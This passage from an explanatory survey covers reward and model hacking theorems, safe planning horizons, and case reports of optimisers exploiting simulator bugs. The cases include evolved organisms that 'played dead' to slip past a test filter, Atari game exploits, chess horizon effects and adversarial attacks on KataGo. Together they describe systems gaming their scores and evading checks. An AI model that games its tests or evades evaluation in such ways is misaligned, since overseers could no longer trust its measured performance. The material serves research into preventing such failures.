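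The proof considers which small change to a policy improves it fastest under each model. If the two models' directions of fastest improvement differ anywhere in the open subset, some small change improves the policy under one model and worsens it under the other, so the policies before and after that change are the misranked pair. If the directions are the same throughout the subset, the mathematical form of the value function implies that the models agree on all policies, so they are equivalent.

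The theorem generalises a result about reward functions from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In one example, the owner of a cleaning robot values three rooms equally. Rewarding the robot for cleaning the attic and the bedroom never reverses the owner's preferences, but rewarding it for the attic alone does, because that ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. The 2022 theorem has the same conditions as the one for models, but its proof relies on a policy's value being linear in the rewards. Value is not linear in the dynamics, so the 2026 paper needed a new proof, which covers both cases.

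Skalse and colleagues show that every finite list of policies, by contrast, allows an unhackable reward function that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true one, although the 2026 paper adds a minor condition. There is no such guarantee for models, but the counterexample is harmless because every possible model ranks its three policies correctly. If an engineer compares a fixed list of gaits with different true values, a sufficiently accurate model will also rank them all correctly.

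### The safe horizon

Some misranked pairs differ so little that the mistake doesn't matter. The 2026 paper therefore introduces a tolerance, e, and asks when two models can rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, each by more than e. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this cannot happen as long as the effective horizon is at most

H = [(1 + e) + √((1 − e)² + 4e/d)] / 2,

where d is again the largest one-step error. The proof uses Lobel and Parr's limit. If each model prefers a different policy by more than e, their disagreements about the two policies' values add up to more than 2e, so at least one disagreement exceeds e. H is the horizon at which Lobel and Parr's limit equals e.

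With e = 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√d. The table compares this with a tolerance of 10 percent of h, the highest possible value.

| Largest one-step error (d) | Safe horizon with a tolerance of 1 point | Safe horizon with a tolerance of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 112 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |

With a tolerance of 1 point, planning about ten times further requires a model a hundred times more accurate. But 1 point is about 9 percent of the highest possible value at a horizon of 11 and only 1 percent at a horizon of 101, so this tolerance becomes stricter as the plan gets longer. If the engineer instead accepts a fixed percentage of the highest possible value, planning ten times further requires a model only about ten times more accurate.

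The formula describes the worst case, and ordinary models can do much better. In a three-state example with γ = 0.9, the paper reports a pair of models with d = 0.81 whose largest inversion was 0.66 points, compared with a theoretical maximum of 8.79. Another pair had a smaller one-step error (d = 0.64) but a larger inversion (4.35 points).

Because d is a maximum, a single bad state can determine it. A model that is perfect except in one pose, where it is completely wrong, has d = 1 and a safe horizon of only 1 + e. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) estimates how much error builds up around each state and adjusts the horizon to match. Unlike the maximum, an average error can be low even when the model makes a rare but serious mistake.

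### What the theorems imply for larger searches

The inevitability theorem shows that a misranked pair exists but doesn't guarantee that a search will find it. The pair could be two nearly identical gaits, or gaits that the proposal distribution never produces. Skalse and colleagues give the same warning about hackable rewards, and suggest that future work weight each misranked pair by how likely optimisation is to encounter it. Both papers also assume finite numbers of states and actions, whereas a real robot's joint angles vary continuously.

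The safe horizon does not depend on the number of candidates. Within it, the model's error about any policy is at most e, so the policy the model ranks first is within 2e of the best one, whether the search compared a hundred policies or a billion. With d = 0.01 and a horizon of 11, the loss is at most 2 points out of 11. Beyond the safe horizon this guarantee does not hold, and the number of candidates can matter.

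A planner that stays within the safe horizon ignores what happens later. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a reliable short-term prediction does not show that a plan is safe in the long run. For example, a robot that plans 11 steps ahead can walk straight towards a staircase 50 steps away. In practice, the best horizon is often a compromise. A planner in *HaM-World* (2026) did best with horizons of 6 to 14 steps on all four tasks tested.

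## Case reports from evolutionary search and video games

The calculations so far used invented gaits and small abstract problems, whereas the evidence from working programs consists largely of researchers' anecdotes about their own experiments. For years these circulated mainly in laboratories and at conferences. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) published what they believe is the first collection of them, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They asked for submissions on mailing lists for researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms, received 90 and printed 32, which cover the work of more than 50 people.

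The collection shows that exploits happen and how they work, but not how common they are. Contributors sent in surprising results, and the organisers picked a "greatest hits" selection. Nobody counted the searches in which nothing odd happened, so the 32 stories could have come from a thousand experiments or a million. Many routine exploits, meanwhile, are never published, because a researcher who notices one usually fixes the bug, reruns the experiment and reports only the final version. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying practitioners to find out how common such surprises are.

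Some of the 32 stories don't involve exploits. Babak Hodjat suspected an exploit when his system solved a signal-routing problem with what looked like too few rules, but he tested the solution on every possible input and it was correct. Other stories involve faulty tests. For example, GenProg, a program-repair system, sometimes passed its tests without repairing anything. The cases below show the most about how a search comes to exploit a flaw.

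### Flaws in simulated physics

In *Evolving Virtual Creatures*, Sims (1994) bred simulated creatures with bodies of jointed blocks and small neural networks that set the force at each joint. When he selected them for swimming, some reached impossible speeds by twitching small body parts very fast. This worked because the simulator calculated motion with the Euler method, which holds speeds and forces at their starting values throughout each time step, so its errors grow when things move quickly.

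In the simplest version of the Euler method, a simulated weight on a spring gains energy that a real one would not. Every step multiplies the weight's energy by 1 + (ωΔt)², where Δt is the length of the step and ω measures how fast the weight swings. With 100 steps per second, a weight that swings back and forth about once every six seconds gains 1 percent of its energy each second, while one that swings ten times as fast gains about 170 percent. Sims's twitching creatures gained energy in much the same way, and the faster they twitched, the more they gained.

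His jumpers exploited a different bug. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the collision code threw it into the air. Sims concluded, in a line that Langdon quotes in a bibliography of genetic programming, that simulation bugs "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". That is plausible for the swimming bug, because a slightly faster twitch produces slightly more speed, but less plausible for one that evolution can't reach through small improvements. Sims's accompanying video, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, draws on many independent simulations and shows the cheats as outtakes, so it doesn't show what share of the runs produced cheats.

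Sims also had trouble even when the physics was accurate. He scored walkers on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, and selection produced tall, rigid creatures that simply fell over. A real tower of blocks would fall just as fast, so the problem was how he scored them. Peter Krcah, who later bred creatures for jumping, had the same problem twice. He first scored the greatest height of a creature's centre of gravity, and occasionally got tall towers that never moved. He then scored how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground, and got creatures on long thin poles that toppled over and swung their feet into the air. Their scores were almost ten times higher than before.

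Nick Cheney and his colleagues evolved soft robots built from small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, because a built-in rule treated them as more stable. Evolution produced robots of only a few cells. With such long steps, the robots' lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them out. The push supplied free energy, and the robots vibrated quickly across the floor.

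The energy a foot gains from sinking into the ground depends heavily on the length of the time step. A foot moving downward at 1 metre per second can sink 1 millimetre in a time step of one thousandth of a second, and 1 centimetre in one ten times as long. If the simulator pushes the foot out as a compressed spring would, the deeper foot gets a hundred times as much energy. The simulator's accuracy depended on the robot being simulated, so an engineer who had checked it on large robots would have found it accurate. Cheney's team increased the damping at the ground, raised the minimum robot size and changed the rule for the time step.

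A similar gap between tested and untested conditions spoiled a search for new forms of carbon. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow molecules known as buckyballs. The search scored each arrangement using the physicists' own well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, and it placed all the atoms on a single point. If a model lets the attraction between atoms keep growing as they approach, without any repulsion at very short range, that arrangement has the lowest energy. Tests on realistic molecules would not reveal this flaw, because real atoms never get that close.

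The physicists patched the model and Punch's team searched again. The new winner also had a very low energy, and it broke another physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration. Each patch removed one flaw, but the search for extreme scores found another.

### Organisms that "played dead"

Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations. Programs that copy themselves faster take over the population, so nobody needs to score them. Ofria wanted to study how populations cope with high mutation rates, so he had to keep copying speed from improving. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, ran the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent.

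Copying speeds stayed constant at first, then began to rise. Ofria noticed that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Mutants that stopped copying themselves whenever those inputs appeared looked slow in the test, so they survived and then copied themselves quickly in the main environment. The test environment in effect simulated the main one, and its flaw was that the inputs never changed.

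Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as in the main environment, which helped but did not solve the problem. Certain tasks sped up copying, and some organisms now performed them only part of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test and could still copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria finally gave up on separate tests. He instead tracked copying speeds along each line of descent in the main environment and deleted any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

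More testing of the same kind would not have helped with the original flaw. The filter removed every mutant it measured as faster, so the only faster mutants left were those it measured wrongly.

### An exploit that appeared almost at once

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft catches a cable that runs to two drums, and the software sets the pressure on the drums. A good controller stops the aircraft without putting much stress on it, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected to need many generations, but the search almost immediately produced controllers with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers.

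Computers store many numbers in a fixed amount of memory, and a number too large for that space can roll over to zero. A 16-bit counter, for example, goes up to 65,535, and adding 1 takes it back to 0. Some of Feldt's controllers created a force so large that the calculation overflowed and the simulator recorded a force of zero. With no force there was no stress on the aircraft, so a controller that would have torn it apart got a perfect score.

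Feldt's case counts against the idea that exploits are mainly a danger of large budgets. In the rare-bug calculation, a small search was fairly safe because only one gait in 10,000 triggered the overflow. Extreme braking takes no skill, so random controllers presumably triggered Feldt's overflow often. If one controller in ten triggers it, 22 candidates give a 90 percent chance of finding one that does. Cutting the budget tenfold or a hundredfold might not have protected him, and increasing it would have made little difference because the search had already settled on the exploit.

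The early success made the flaw easier to catch. Feldt became suspicious because the problem seemed too hard to solve so quickly. He found no error in the evolutionary algorithm, then turned to the simulator. If the same exploit had appeared after a week of steady improvement, he might well have mistaken it for a real solution produced by the long search.

Simulator bugs can also make a search slower. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot arm towards a target. After a change to the simulator, the search took five times as long. The change had disabled the arm's main motor, a bug that checking only for suspiciously high scores would have missed. The search still found a solution, in which the arm swung its elbow hard enough to turn the whole robot.

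### Q*bert at two search budgets

Chrabaszcz and colleagues applied their evolution strategy to Q*bert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. The program scored each of the 798 candidates in a generation on a single game. They trained three times, saved the network from each run at the "1 hour" and "5 hours" budgets, and tested every saved network on 30 new games. They did the same for an evolution strategy from OpenAI. The table gives the mean score over the 30 games, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

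| Training run, ranked at each budget | "1 hour" | "5 hours" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain evolution strategy, best run | 8,000 ± 0 | 263,242 ± 433,050 |
| Plain evolution strategy, middle run | 6,625 ± 0 | 16,673 ± 6 |
| Plain evolution strategy, lowest run | 5,850 ± 0 | 5,137 ± 4,094 |
| OpenAI's strategy, best run | 8,275 ± 0 | 12,775 ± 0 |
| OpenAI's strategy, middle run | 1,400 ± 0 | 5,075 ± 0 |
| OpenAI's strategy, lowest run | 1,250 ± 0 | 4,300 ± 0 |

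In the run with the very high mean score, the network completes the first level and then hops about, apparently at random. The platforms blink, the game doesn't advance to the next level, and the score rises rapidly to nearly a million points by the time limit. The best previously reported score was around 24,000. According to Lehman and colleagues, even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know of the bug.

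The mean of 263,242 is not close to the score of any of the 30 games. The network failed to trigger the bug in 22 of them and scored low, and it must have scored close to a million in the other 8. Training could still select for such an unreliable exploit because each candidate played only one game. If all 798 candidates in a generation had the same 8-in-30 chance, about 210 would trigger the bug, and the search would choose all 50 parents from these lucky games. Scoring each candidate on several games would make the ranking depend less on luck, but the average would still favour the exploit by a wide margin.

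The two published accounts of another Q*bert trick differ. The player's character jumps off the pyramid when an enemy is close, the enemy follows it to its death, and the program does this over and over. Lehman and colleagues call this a known bug and report that the game fails to count the jump as a lost life. Chrabaszcz and colleagues, in the original paper, write that the character does lose a life, but that killing the enemy earns enough points to win it back. On that description, the program is collecting points repeatedly within the rules. The original paper's list of contributions mentions "bugs" in one game, but its analysis applies the word only to the blinking platforms. Chrabaszcz and Hutter also co-wrote the later collection with Lehman, so its version might be a correction.

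Only one of the three runs found the bug at "5 hours", so the jump from "1 hour" is not strong evidence that a larger budget leads to exploits. One success in three runs is compatible with a true chance of finding the bug in five hours of anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent. No successes in three runs at the smaller budget is compatible with a chance of up to about 71 percent. OpenAI's strategy had the same budget and never found the bug. Extra training also did not reliably improve ordinary play. The lowest mean at "5 hours" is below all three means at "1 hour", so at least one run of the plain strategy got worse.

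### Search with a saved game

An emulator is a program that imitates a game console. It can usually save the state of a game and restore it later, so a search can try thousands of continuations from the same point, much as a tree search does.

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System. The program derives a score for each game from a recording of a person playing, so Murphy did not have to write one. Some of the console's 2,048 bytes of general memory hold facts such as the current level or the player's position, and the program looks for lists of bytes whose values tend to go up as the person plays. It compares lists in dictionary order, so a later byte counts only if all the earlier ones are equal. With the list "world, level", a move from level 4 of world 1 to level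 1 of world 2 counts as progress, even though the level number falls.

The program generates many such lists and gives more weight to those that rise over the whole recording. A second program then searches for button presses that make the weighted lists rise. Murphy counts exploiting bugs among the "novel and impressive" things his method can do. He reports in a summary of later results that the method works on dozens of games without modification, and that some of its play is impressive and some "hilariously bad".

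Murphy reports that he spent a long time tuning the search before he discovered a mistake in the weights. He meant each list's weight to be its value at the end of the recording minus its value at the start, but the code used only the value at the end. A list that began and ended at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 showed no progress, but got a weight of 0.9 instead of 0. Tuning the search had not revealed that the evaluator was limiting the program, and correcting the weights improved the results enormously.

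Go-Explore, a later search method, provides something that most case reports lack: a count of how many runs ended in an exploit. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, used it on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player may need hundreds of precise actions to reach the next reward. The method works as follows:

1. Shrink each screen to a coarse grey image of 11 by 8 pixels, and treat screens with the same image as one place.
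2. Keep an archive of every place reached, with the actions that led there and a saved game.
3. Choose a place, favouring those that the search has rarely visited, and load its saved game.
4. Take random actions for 100 steps. Add any new places to the archive, and replace the route to an old place if the new route scores higher, or scores the same in fewer steps.

Ecoffet and colleagues ran the search 100 times, with a budget of 1.2 billion game frames per run. It completed the first level in 57 runs, and in 51 of those its highest-scoring route used a bug known as the treasure room curse. The treasure room is the last room of a level, and the game normally moves the player on after a short time. A particular sequence of actions prevents this and lets the player collect an endless supply of gems worth 1,000 points each.

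In a further 50 runs, the team gave the search more information about each place, including the player's position, the room and the level, and made it favour places in the highest level reached so far. Every run completed at least seven levels, and the average best score rose from about 57,000 to 148,000. None of the highest-scoring routes used the bug, so they earned their points by clearing levels. The bug was still in the game, but the search mostly explored elsewhere and found routes that scored higher.

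The team changed the information the search used and where it looked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of budget. It does show that such changes can matter more than the amount of computation. Ecoffet and colleagues note that standard learning algorithms had failed to complete the first level with as many as 22 billion frames, about 18 times the budget of a Go-Explore run. UCT, the tree search described earlier, scored zero on this game even when planning inside the emulator, so it had no chance to exploit the treasure room.

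Better methods have kept exposing new faults in Montezuma's Revenge. *First return, then explore* (2020), which describes a later version of Go-Explore, reports that the score rolls over when it passes 1 million. The Arcade Learning Environment, the emulator package that most researchers use for Atari games, then registers a penalty of 1 million points, which affects only programs that play extremely well. The package also stops a player on their last life from advancing to the next level, though the original game allows it. Some trained programs had learned to sacrifice lives as a shortcut, so they often reached the treasure room on their last life and got stuck.

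More than seven years after the first Go-Explore paper, *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) described another bug. In one room, the player can jump from a rope to the platform where a skull rolls back and forth. If the player touches the platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and awards points. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so a program can keep fetching it for more points, and it then stops exploring. Researchers had tested algorithms on this game for years without documenting the bug, which suggests that the failure of weaker searches to find bugs is poor evidence that a simulator has none.

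### Memorised moves and sticky actions

Atari games are deterministic, which is easier to exploit than any particular bug. The original console had no source of randomness, so a game always starts in the same state, and the same joystick movements always lead to the same result. A program can therefore score well by memorising one good sequence of actions, without looking at the screen. The emulator reproduces this behaviour faithfully, but researchers use the games to measure whether a program can make good decisions in varied situations, which a memorised sequence doesn't show.

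Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) demonstrated the problem in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* with a deliberately crude program called the Brute. It stores every sequence of actions it has tried as a branch of a tree, along with the points earned. Because the games have no randomness, one attempt is enough to determine a sequence's exact score. The Brute replays the best sequence found so far, occasionally takes a random action, and keeps the change if it leads to a higher score. In an earlier test, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

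Their remedy, called sticky actions, makes the emulator ignore the program's new action with probability 0.25 on every frame and repeat the previous one. This delays a change of action by a third of a frame on average, or about 6 milliseconds, which a human player would hardly notice. But a memorised sequence with 20 changes of action has a 0.3 percent chance of running exactly as recorded.

Machado and colleagues trained the Brute and two learning algorithms for 50 million frames, with and without sticky actions. One of the learning algorithms was DQN, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action from the screen.

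| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute lost between 62 and 100 percent of its score, while DQN's score changed by at most 11 percent. Sarsa, the simpler of the two learning algorithms, lost between 1 and 19 percent. In Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scored highest of the three programs without sticky actions and lowest with them. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for this kind of research, uses sticky actions by default. Its developers found that sticky actions usually lower the scores of DQN and its successor Rainbow, but that Rainbow still scores higher.

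A common alternative is to begin each game with a random number of idle steps. Machado and colleagues object that the game is still fully predictable after these steps, so programs like the Brute still do well. They add that a perfectly timed sequence of actions can still exploit bugs, and give Q*bert as an example. Chrabaszcz and colleagues were using random idle steps when their network found the blinking platforms.

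Sticky actions work against exploits that need exact timing. A program that adjusts its actions to what is on the screen could still carry out an exploit that tolerates small delays. Nobody measured whether the treasure room curse tolerates them. Ecoffet and colleagues trained their final networks with sticky actions, but only after removing every route that used the curse.

Ecoffet and colleagues also describe how extra search can make a predictable simulator more misleading. For example, a robot might have to cross a busy highway, either by running through the traffic or by taking a longer route over a bridge. If the simulated traffic is the same every time, the search can keep reloading a saved game until it finds a gap between the cars, which gives it a short route that works on every replay. A small search will probably miss the gap and settle for the bridge, while a large one will almost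 certainly choose the highway. In real traffic, that plan would nearly always destroy the robot. They suggest keeping many different routes, so that the bridge is still available when training with random traffic shows that the highway route is unreliable.

### What the cases imply about search budgets

The exploits appeared at very different points in the searches. Feldt's appeared almost immediately, and Ofria's only after his filter had seemed to work for a while. One Q*bert run found its bug somewhere between the two budgets, while Go-Explore's successful runs needed an average of 640 million frames just to complete the first level. A small budget therefore doesn't rule out exploits. A trial run without exploits is also weak evidence that the full search will have none, because the full search may reach parts of the problem that the trial didn't.

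These cases cannot show how fast the risk of exploitation grows with the search budget. In most of them, the researchers ran the search at one budget, noticed something odd and fixed it. Go-Explore does provide a count, 51 exploits in 57 successful runs, but for only one budget. Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared two budgets, with only three runs at each. If a search had a 10 percent chance of finding a certain bug in each hour, it would find the bug in 10 percent of one-hour runs and 41 percent of five-hour runs. A team would need roughly 30 runs at each budget to detect even that large a difference reliably.

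The cases also provide little evidence about harm. A broken aircraft is clearly worse than an undamaged one, but nobody measured how well Sims's swimmers or Cheney's robots would have done in accurate physics, or whether a winner from earlier in the search would have done better.

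## Controlled experiments on game trees with exact rules

In chess or Go the simulator is exact, so a program that plays badly has either misjudged unfinished positions or combined good judgements in the wrong way. Researchers can also run one program at many search budgets and count how often it wins over hundreds of games at each budget, a measurement that most of the evolutionary cases lacked.

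### The horizon effect

A chess program can rarely search to the end of the game. It stops at some depth and rates the positions it reaches, mainly by counting the pieces on each side. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, called the resulting errors the "horizon effect".

The standard example comes from Berliner's thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974). A black pawn attacks White's bishop on the square a4. The bishop can retreat to b3, but another black pawn then advances to c4 and traps it there. A human player sees at once that White will lose the bishop. Now suppose a program searches three plies ahead, where a ply is one move by one player. After that it follows only captures until the position is quiet, so that it doesn't stop halfway through an exchange. Programmers call this last part a quiescence search. Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the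 Horizon (1)*, reconstructs the program's calculation in modern notation:

1. If the bishop retreats to b3, Black's pawn moves to c4. The three-ply search sees this and counts the bishop as lost.
2. If White instead pushes a pawn to e5, it attacks Black's knight. Should Black take the bishop, White takes the knight and the material stays level. Black does better to take the pawn, and White then retreats the bishop to b3. The three plies are now used up. Black's trapping move is not a capture, so the quiescence search ignores it, and White seems to have lost only a pawn.
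3. The program therefore pushes the pawn, and Black takes it. The bishop is still in danger, so the program finds another delay: it gives up a rook for Black's bishop and then retreats its own bishop to b3.

Black can still trap the bishop, and White has also lost a pawn and a rook for a bishop. Berliner saw programs continue like this for five or six moves in a row, until a winning position became hopeless.

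The piece count is correct in every position the program reaches, but it leaves out what happens next. The search selects the pawn push because this move delays the loss of the bishop until after the last position the program rates. In that respect, the choice resembles the exploits in the previous section, although the simulator has no flaw.

The effect can also make a program take a gain too early. In another of Berliner's positions, White can win a knight for a pawn immediately. If White made two quiet bishop moves first, Black could not give up the knight for the pawn, and the pawn would become a queen. A three-ply search doesn't reach the promotion, so the program takes the knight.

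Richard Greenblatt, who wrote a leading chess program of the 1960s, had it search two plies further along any line that looked best. This exposes the trap in the bishop example, but not threats that take two or more moves to carry out. Berliner thought that searching deeper could never fully solve the problem, since for any depth it is easy to construct a position that defeats the search. The Chessprogramming wiki lists later remedies, such as searching further whenever a king is in check.

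More search does fix individual cases. Friedel describes an endgame in which Black wins easily by giving up a rook. Many programs of the early 1980s gave away four pawns, one after another, to postpone losing the rook, and only drew. Today's programs find a forced win in a second or two.

Friedel also used the effect against a chess computer. In one position, capturing a trapped knight immediately would have lost him the game, so he moved his king away instead. The computer gave up pawns to delay losing the knight, and Friedel got a draw.

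### Why deeper minimax search can make worse choices

Minimax is the standard way to choose a move from a deep search. The program rates the positions at its depth limit and works backwards, giving each earlier position the rating of the best move for whoever is to play there. In the early 1980s, as Nguyen and Ramanujan recount, Beal, Nau and Pearl found artificial games in which deeper searches produced worse moves, although programmers generally expected the opposite. This effect became known as lookahead pathology. In these games, each final position is a win or a loss independently of all the others.

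A small calculation shows how errors can grow. Suppose every position offers two moves, and a won position has exactly one winning move. At the depth limit, the program has an independent 10 percent chance of misjudging each position. Both moves from a lost position lead to positions that are won for the opponent. The program mistakes the lost position for a win if it misjudges either of them, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. It mistakes a won position for a loss only if it misjudges the result of the winning move and judges the other one correctly, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 percent. Repeating the calculation gives an error rate of about 17 percent two plies above the depth limit, 27 percent four plies above it and 36 percent six plies above it.

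The optimizer's curse applies at every level of the tree, because each player chooses the best of several unreliable ratings. But the calculation assumes that the program judges late positions no better than early ones, and that its errors about neighbouring positions are unrelated. Neither assumption usually holds in real games.

*A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013), a reissued paper from the 1980s, tested one difference between artificial and real games by running the same program with two evaluators. One recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, and the program played worse as it searched deeper. The other recognised wins at various levels, as a chess program recognises checkmate whenever it occurs, and deeper search no longer made the program play worse. *Research Re* (2024), an older thesis on minimax search, describes another difference.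 Minimax works poorly when the value of a position has little to do with the values of the positions that follow it.

Nau and colleagues brought these explanations together in 2010. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan, they found that pathology depends on three factors:

- **Branching.** With more moves in each position, there are more chances that the program overrates one of them.
- **Local similarity.** In chess, a side that is a queen ahead usually stays well ahead for the next few moves. Ratings of later positions are then also evidence about the current one. Where neighbouring positions have unrelated values, this evidence is missing.
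- **Granularity.** This is the number of different ratings the evaluator can give. An evaluator that can only rate positions "good" or "bad" produces many ties, and the program has to choose between tied moves blindly.

Pathology was worst with many moves per position, low similarity and a coarse evaluator. Nau and colleagues found it in certain parts of chess and some variants of Kalah, a game played with seeds and pits, but it was not widespread in real games.

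### Monte Carlo tree search in critical win-loss games

MCTS averages the results below a move instead of taking the best one, so the minimax findings don't automatically apply to it. Nguyen and Ramanujan tested it on artificial games, called critical win-loss games, in which they know the true value of every position. In a lost position, every move loses. In a won position, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each other move loses it with a fixed probability, the critical rate. At a critical rate of 0, no move is a mistake, and at 1, every won position has exactly one winning move.

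They also estimated critical rates in chess with Stockfish, a strong chess engine, using samples of about 20,000 positions. In 40 to 50 percent of the positions, more than 90 percent of the alternative moves changed which side Stockfish favoured. This estimate may make chess look less forgiving than it is, because it treats every position as won for one side, even when the engine rates the sides almost equal and a draw is likely.

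For the main experiment, they generated 500 games, each 50 plies deep, for every combination of critical rate, number of moves per position, evaluator and exploration constant c. To imitate a realistic evaluator, they drew each position's score at random from the ratings that Stockfish, without searching, gives to won or lost chess positions. They then ran UCT, the standard form of MCTS, with budgets from 10 to 100,000 iterations and recorded how often it chose a correct first move. Pathology here means that accuracy with a larger budget falls below accuracy with 10 iterations.

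At a critical rate of 1, UCT showed pathology in every setting. At 0.9, the pathology was clearest with many moves per position and a high exploration constant, and at 0.5 it was almost absent. The results at a critical rate of 1 also held in games 200 and 2,000 plies deep. Minimax search also showed pathology, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above. In the artificial games from the 1980s, however, UCT showed little or no pathology.

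An inaccurate evaluator is not required. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that, at a critical rate of 1, a UCT search with a budget of N positions can show pathology even if its evaluator is perfect, provided that c is at least

√( N³ / (2 log N) ).

For N = 10,000, this constant is about 230,000, whereas the earlier UCB1 example used c = 1. Such a high constant makes UCT explore all moves evenly, whatever their results. In the experiments, pathology often appeared at much lower constants. When the researchers gave UCT the true value of every position, pathology appeared only with heavy exploration.

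The proof rests on how quickly wins and losses mix further down the tree. Take two positions with the same player to move, one won and one lost. Let f be the share of positions 2d plies below that are won for this player, let b be the number of moves per position and let γ be the critical rate. Two plies further down, the share is

f(2d+2) = k² × f(2d) + 1 − k, with k = 1 − γ(1 − 1/b).

With a critical rate of 1 and two moves per position, k is ½. The shares start at 1 and 0 and converge quickly:

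| Plies below the start | Share won, below a won position | Share won, below a lost position | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | 0.625 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.6719 | 0.6563 | 0.0156 |

(The paper also prints a formula that gives the share directly, but it contains a slip and yields 1.5 at depth 0. The step-by-step version above is correct.)

A program that evaluates only the positions directly after its two moves measures the full difference between them, but one that explores evenly and averages everything it finds measures less of that difference the deeper it searches. Each level of the tree contains exactly one more winning position on the better side, so ten full levels contain 10 extra wins among 1,023 positions. If the evaluator's errors are independent, their combined size grows with the square root of the number of positions, to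 about 32 times the error for a single position. Because the noise grows more than the tenfold increase in extra wins, the larger search is more likely to pick the wrong move.

The same formula helps explain the other results. With ten moves per position, the difference shrinks a hundredfold every two plies instead of fourfold. At a critical rate of 0.5 with two moves per position, it shrinks by less than half.

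Dilution is a different problem from exploiting a flaw. A search that exploits an overflow bug becomes more and more certain to choose one bad candidate, whose score is far too high. Under dilution, the scores of good and bad moves become nearly equal, and the choice approaches a random one. Improving the simulator can't fix this, because the simulator is already exact. Exploring less evenly would help, since the program would spend more visits on the strongest replies instead of averaging over blunders.

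### More search usually helps in real games

Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether UCT behaves this way in any real game, and recommend that users measure its performance at several search budgets before relying on it. Most evidence from real games, however, links deeper search to better play. *Research Re* cites several studies that found this link to be strong. Faster hardware, which allowed deeper searches, was a main reason for the success of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue.

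The same holds for programs that combine MCTS with neural networks. The best-known is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. Its tree search uses a neural network to suggest promising moves and estimate the chance of winning. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained many AlphaZero-style programs on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A less-trained program could make up for its weaker network by searching more. With ten times as much computation for training, a program needed only about a tenth as much for search during play to reach the same strength.

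*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) uses Jones's data to predict how strong larger searches will be from the strength of smaller ones. These data isolate the effect of the search budget well because every program used 64 tree positions per move during training, and only the number during play varied.

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that KataGo's network without search plays like one of Europe's top 100 players. With 4,096 visits (simulations) per move, KataGo is much stronger than any human.

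A program can beat strong opponents and still misjudge some positions. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) cites a study of Awari, a board game small enough to compute perfect play. Two top programs that people had assumed to be almost perfect chose a correct move in only 82 and 87 percent of cases. Ordinary opponents may rarely reach the positions where such errors matter, but an opponent can deliberately search for those positions.

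### Adversarial play against KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. It learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The team could run that network on any position but could not inspect its weights. Two search budgets matter in such a contest. The adversary uses computation to find a mistake in KataGo's evaluations, and KataGo uses computation on each move, which might correct the mistake in time.

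The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games when KataGo played without search, and its training used only 0.13 percent as much computation as KataGo's. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. When KataGo searched with 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15 percent, but it was 88 percent if the adversary simulated KataGo's search exactly. The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

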